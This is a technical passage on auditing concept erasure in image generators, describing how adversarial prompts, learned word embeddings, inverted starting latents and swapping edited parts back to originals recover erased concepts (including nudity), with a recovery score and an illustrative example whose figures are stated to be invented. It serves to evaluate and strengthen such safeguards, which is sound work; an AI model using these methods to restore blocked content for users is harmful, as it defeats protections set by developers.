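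## Testing a system part by part

A grid of tests can show both which part of a generator blocks a concept and what kind of access gets past the block, something a single attack success rate can't do. Each row keeps one part edited and restores the others to their original versions, and each column gives the attacker a different level of access.

| Edited part | Text | Word embeddings | Conditioning embeddings | Starting noise and activations |
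|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Measure | Measure | Original model's rate | Original model's rate |
| Cross-attention keys and values | Measure | Measure | Measure | Measure |
| Rest of the denoiser | Measure | Measure | Measure | Measure |
| Whole edited system | Measure | Measure | Measure | Measure |

An attacker who supplies conditioning embeddings bypasses the text encoder, so the results for two entries in the grid are known in advance. They are still worth running to check the attack. Each of the other entries needs rates for the original model, the edited model and a never-trained baseline, all measured under the same attack. The grid doesn't cover access to the weights, which needs separate relearning tests.

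### Checking that there is something to recover

The test that takes the least work is to compare the edited model's weights with the original's, which needs no images. Shi and colleagues did this for each edited model, using the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the original. In their copy of MACE, the text encoder was identical to the original and only 32 cross-attention matrices differed, the same ones that UCE edits. A tester can skip the row for any part that the edit did not change.

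Next, the tester confirms that the original model draws the object when given its name and that the edited model doesn't. Shi and colleagues' SAE-Audit does this for every combination of prompt and random seed, and keeps a case only if it passes three checks:

1. The original model's image for the concept's prompt scores high enough on a detector.
2. The original model's image for a matched prompt, with "dog" in place of "cat" for instance, scores low.
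3. The edited model's image for the concept's prompt scores low.

The second check catches detectors that respond to the scene rather than the concept. Shi and colleagues generally set the thresholds on scenes they kept out of the final test.

They applied the checks to 13 concepts and six edits, with 200 cases for each of the 78 combinations. In 21% of all cases, the original model passed its two checks but the edited model still drew the concept. Eleven combinations had too few usable cases left to audit. When they tested an edit called SPEED on bicycles, the edited model still drew the bicycle in 146 of the 200 cases, and only 25 cases passed all three checks.

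Testers should report these failures next to the attack results. If an edit fails on most ordinary prompts and resists attacks on the rest, the attack success rate alone makes it look strong.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, show what happens without this step. They erased several objects at once from SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion 1.4. For six of the eight existing methods they compared, a classifier still found the objects in 64% to 78% of images when the prompt simply named them, compared with 87% for the unedited model. The attack success rates of 68% to 92% therefore reveal little about hidden knowledge. One prompt attack on STEREO was slightly less successful (68.2%) than simply naming the objects (72.2%).

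The other two methods, UCE and RECE, brought the rate to zero, but only because the edited models collapsed. FID, which measures distance from real photographs, rose from 11.9 to more than 35. So the first step also has to include prompts for unrelated objects.

### Exchanging the parts

If a developer edited two parts, the tester runs four combinations: both original, both edited, and each edited part with the original version of the other. The tester uses the same prompts and starting noise for all four. If the two edited parts were trained together, one may not work properly with the original version of the other, so the tester also runs the check on unrelated objects for each combination.

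Deng and colleagues use this kind of exchange during training. Their edit changes both the cross-attention and the self-attention layers of the denoiser. At intervals they restore the original cross-attention matrices, run the model on the concept's name, and train the self-attention layers until the prediction matches the one for an empty prompt. This makes the self-attention edit block the concept without help from the cross-attention edit. They don't report how often the finished model draws the concept when its original cross-attention is restored.

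The table lists what a tester can conclude from the main patterns.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The edited system draws the object from its name | The erasure failed, and attacks add little |
| The object returns in full with the original text encoder | The encoder did all the blocking, and the denoiser can still draw the object |
| The object returns in full with the original denoiser | The encoder still directs the denoiser to the object, but the edited denoiser may have lost it |
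| Either edited part blocks the object alone | Replacing one part doesn't undo the erasure under this attack |
| Only the two edited parts together block the object | Replacing either part undoes the erasure |
| An attack works equally well on the edited and never-trained models | The attack may have supplied the object |
| All attacks fail, and so do prompts for unrelated objects | The edit damaged the model generally |
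| All attacks stay at the never-trained rate, and unrelated objects survive | The object counts as removed at the levels tested, unless a stronger attack brings it back |

The second and third rows differ because an exchange can also supply knowledge. The original denoiser can draw a church, unlike the original text encoder. Restoring only the cross-attention keys and values falls in between. By Deng and colleagues' figures, these contain roughly 19 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and make up 13.27% of the U-Net in SDXL. That could be enough to carry some of an object's appearance, so a recovery is weaker evidence here, except for edits like UCE, where the question can be settled by algebra.

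If an erasure looks strong but disappears when the tester replaces one part, the result applies to that part but not to the system as a whole.

The same method works for vision-language models, with the image encoder, projector and language model as the rows, and typed questions, uploaded pictures and projected vectors as the columns. A language model on its own has no such obvious parts, but a tester can swap groups of layers.

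### Probing each entrance, then the whole

After the exchanges, the tester attacks each entrance, with the same budget for all three models. The results are easier to compare as a recovery score:

$$R=\frac{r_{\text{edited}}-r_{\text{never}}}{r_{\text{original}}-r_{\text{never}}},$$

where each $r$ is the success rate of the same attack on a different model. A score of 0 means that the attack does no better than on a model that never saw the object, and 1 means that it does as well as on the original.

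The recovery score compares an attack's results with the unedited model's, not with the total number of images. In Shi and colleagues' test on new scenes, the attack produced 7 detectable cats in 48 images, while the unedited model produced only 21 on the same prompts. If their random control, which produced none, stands in for the never-trained model they lacked, the recovery score is 7/21, or 0.33.

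The last step is to attack the system as people will use it, with its filters, its usual sampler and all its text encoders in place. The tester should also run it without the filters and without any defences in the sampling code, because these can lower the recovery rate whichever input the attacker uses, without changing what the generator can draw. Weng and colleagues propose a sampling defence that finds the part of a half-finished image that corresponds to the erased concept and replaces it with noise. Against an attack that starts from an inverted image, it cut the recovery rate for ESD from 92.9% to 35.1%. Results with this defence should be reported in a separate row because it can be removed.

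### A worked example

Suppose a developer erases the concept of accordions from an image generator by training only its text encoder. The numbers in this example are invented, and each rate comes from 200 images. The never-trained baseline is a generator with the original text encoder and a denoiser that was never trained on images of accordions.

| Attack (invented results) | Original | Edited | Never trained | Recovery score |
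|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the word "accordion" | 92% | 2% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Search for an adversarial prompt | 94% | 12% | 2% | 0.11 |
| Learned word embedding | 90% | 38% | 14% | 0.32 |
| Original encoder's conditioning embeddings | 92% | 92% | 1% | 1.00 |
| Inverted starting latent | 88% | 86% | 83% | 0.60 |

The first line passes the eligibility check because the original model draws accordions when asked and the edited one almost never does. Suppose also that the detector finds an accordion in only one of 200 pictures of guitars, and that the edited model draws other instruments as well as before. Comparing the files shows that only the text encoder has changed, so there is only one swap to test. Putting the original encoder back into the edited model returns the rate of accordion pictures to 92%.

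For the learned word, the calculation is

$$R=\frac{38-14}{90-14}=\frac{24}{76}\approx0.32.$$

The 0.32 measures how well this attack gets past the edited encoder, not how much of the concept remains. The denoiser is unchanged, so it keeps all of its ability to draw accordions, as the fourth line confirms. Without the 14% in the baseline column, the tester would have counted some accordions that the learned word produced by combining bellows and piano keys.

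The starting latent gives a score of 0.60, which is almost meaningless. The attack works nearly as well on a model trained without accordions as on the original, and dividing by the five-point gap between them makes the score unreliable.

If the developer offers the generator as a service with an image filter that catches three in four accordions, the share of attempts with the learned word that get an accordion through to the user falls from 38% to about 10%. That figure is useful to the operator, but the filter doesn't change the underlying model.

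The developer can claim that the edit blocks the word "accordion" and most adversarial prompts and gives partial protection against learned words, but not that it removed accordions from the generator. CLIP's training data of captioned pictures probably included accordions, so the baseline lacks them only in its denoiser.

### Measurement error

A result of zero is weaker than it looks. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

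$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is 5.8% for 50 trials and 3.0% for 100, and reaching 1% takes about 300 trials. Published tests are often small. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses 50 prompts each for Van Gogh and tench and 95 for nudity. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* generates 100 images of each erased concept and reports how often a detector finds it.

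The recovery score is calculated from three rates, so it combines the errors in all three. In the accordion example, the learned word's score is 0.32, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.10 either way. For the starting latent, the score's denominator is the five-point gap between the original and never-trained models. The margin of error on that gap is about seven points, so the true denominator could be zero.

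These calculations treat every image as a separate trial. If all 200 images use one learned word, they test a single search, and another search might find a better word or none. A tester needs to run several searches for each model and calculate the error across them. Shi and colleagues similarly resample their six new scene types as whole groups, because images of the same scene tend to succeed or fail together.

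Detectors add errors of their own. Suppose that a detector fires on a share $s$ of images that show the object and on a share $f$ of those that don't. If the object really appears in a share $p$ of images, the measured rate is

$$r=f+(s-f)\,p.$$

Substituting this into the recovery score cancels $s$ and $f$, so a detector that makes the same kinds of mistake on all three models makes the score noisier but doesn't bias it. This is a good reason to report the score alongside the attacked rate.

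Unfortunately, attacked models tend to produce unusual images, on which detectors make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues describe several cases:

- Some attacked images were nearly uniform orange fields, which a style classifier scored at 0.84 to 0.93 for Van Gogh, just under the cutoff of 0.951. The classifier had five options and seems to have chosen his name by elimination.
- One intervention produced detectable bicycles in almost every image, but the bicycle frames filled the picture. A detector found the person that the prompt also asked for in only 1% of these images, against at least 99% before the intervention.
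- For Seurat's style, recovery from an ESD edit fell from 94% to 19% when they gave the classifier "a pointillist painting" as another option. The original model's own images fell only from 88% to 75%.

Some of these errors are easy to guard against. Shi and colleagues ran their bicycle detector on motorcycles, which scored up to 0.41, so they set the cutoff at 0.6. Cars scored up to 0.52 as trucks, so they set the truck cutoff at 0.7. For nudity they used NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, at its conventional cutoff of 0.6. That cutoff doesn't guarantee a low error rate on distorted images, so a tester should have people check a sample of each model's images.

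People can also judge whether an image shows the whole concept. Shi and colleagues' raters found that even the unedited model drew a recognisable cat in the requested scene in only 16 of 20 images.

### What existing benchmarks test

Most benchmarks test only text prompts. The broadest recent one, *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), covers 206 concepts with 13 measures. Its prompts include the concept's name, synonyms, and descriptions that omit the name, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for a dog. With MACE, erased objects were absent from 98.6% of images when the prompt used the name, but from only 70.5% when it used a long description.

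EMMA also reports the unedited model's results, which help interpret some scores. On long descriptions of celebrities, UCE has an erasure score of 99.7%, but the unedited model already scores 92.5% because it rarely draws the right person from such descriptions, so there was little to erase. Wei and colleagues compare EMMA with ten earlier benchmarks by their concepts, prompts, side effects and efficiency. The comparison has no column for embedding access or for the part of the model being tested.

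Weng and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to covering the grid's columns. It tests text, learned word embeddings and inverted starting latents, and it tests the last two both with and without access to the edited model. With that access and an empty prompt, inverted latents brought the erased object back in more than 92% of images for ESD, UCE and Receler. The benchmark lacks a never-trained baseline, which is needed to interpret those rates because inversion can sometimes rebuild a picture even through an untrained network.

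| Evaluation | Text | Embeddings | Other entrances | Exchange of parts | Never-trained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Names, synonyms, descriptions | No | No | No | No |
| Weng and colleagues | Names, adversarial prompts | Learned words | Inverted latents | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Names, adversarial prompts | Learned words | Partial images, added noise | No | No |
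| Deng and colleagues | Names, three prompt attacks | No | Partly finished images | During training only | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Names with matched prompts, adversarial prompts | Learned words | Activations, inverted latents | No | No, but a random control |

A further weakness of Deng and colleagues' evaluation is that they train their method with signals from their main audit, a completion test like Lu and colleagues'. Their method scores 0.82 on one measure of removal, where higher is better, and no other method exceeds 0.26. That lead might shrink on a test that the method wasn't trained for, such as one that uses a learned embedding.

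Filling in the missing columns of this table would take considerable resources but is feasible. Exchanging parts requires no training. For painting styles, the earlier photograph-trained generator could serve as an approximate never-trained baseline. For everyday objects, training a small generator twice, once with accordions and once without, would show how often each attack produces an accordion even when the generator never learned what one looks like.
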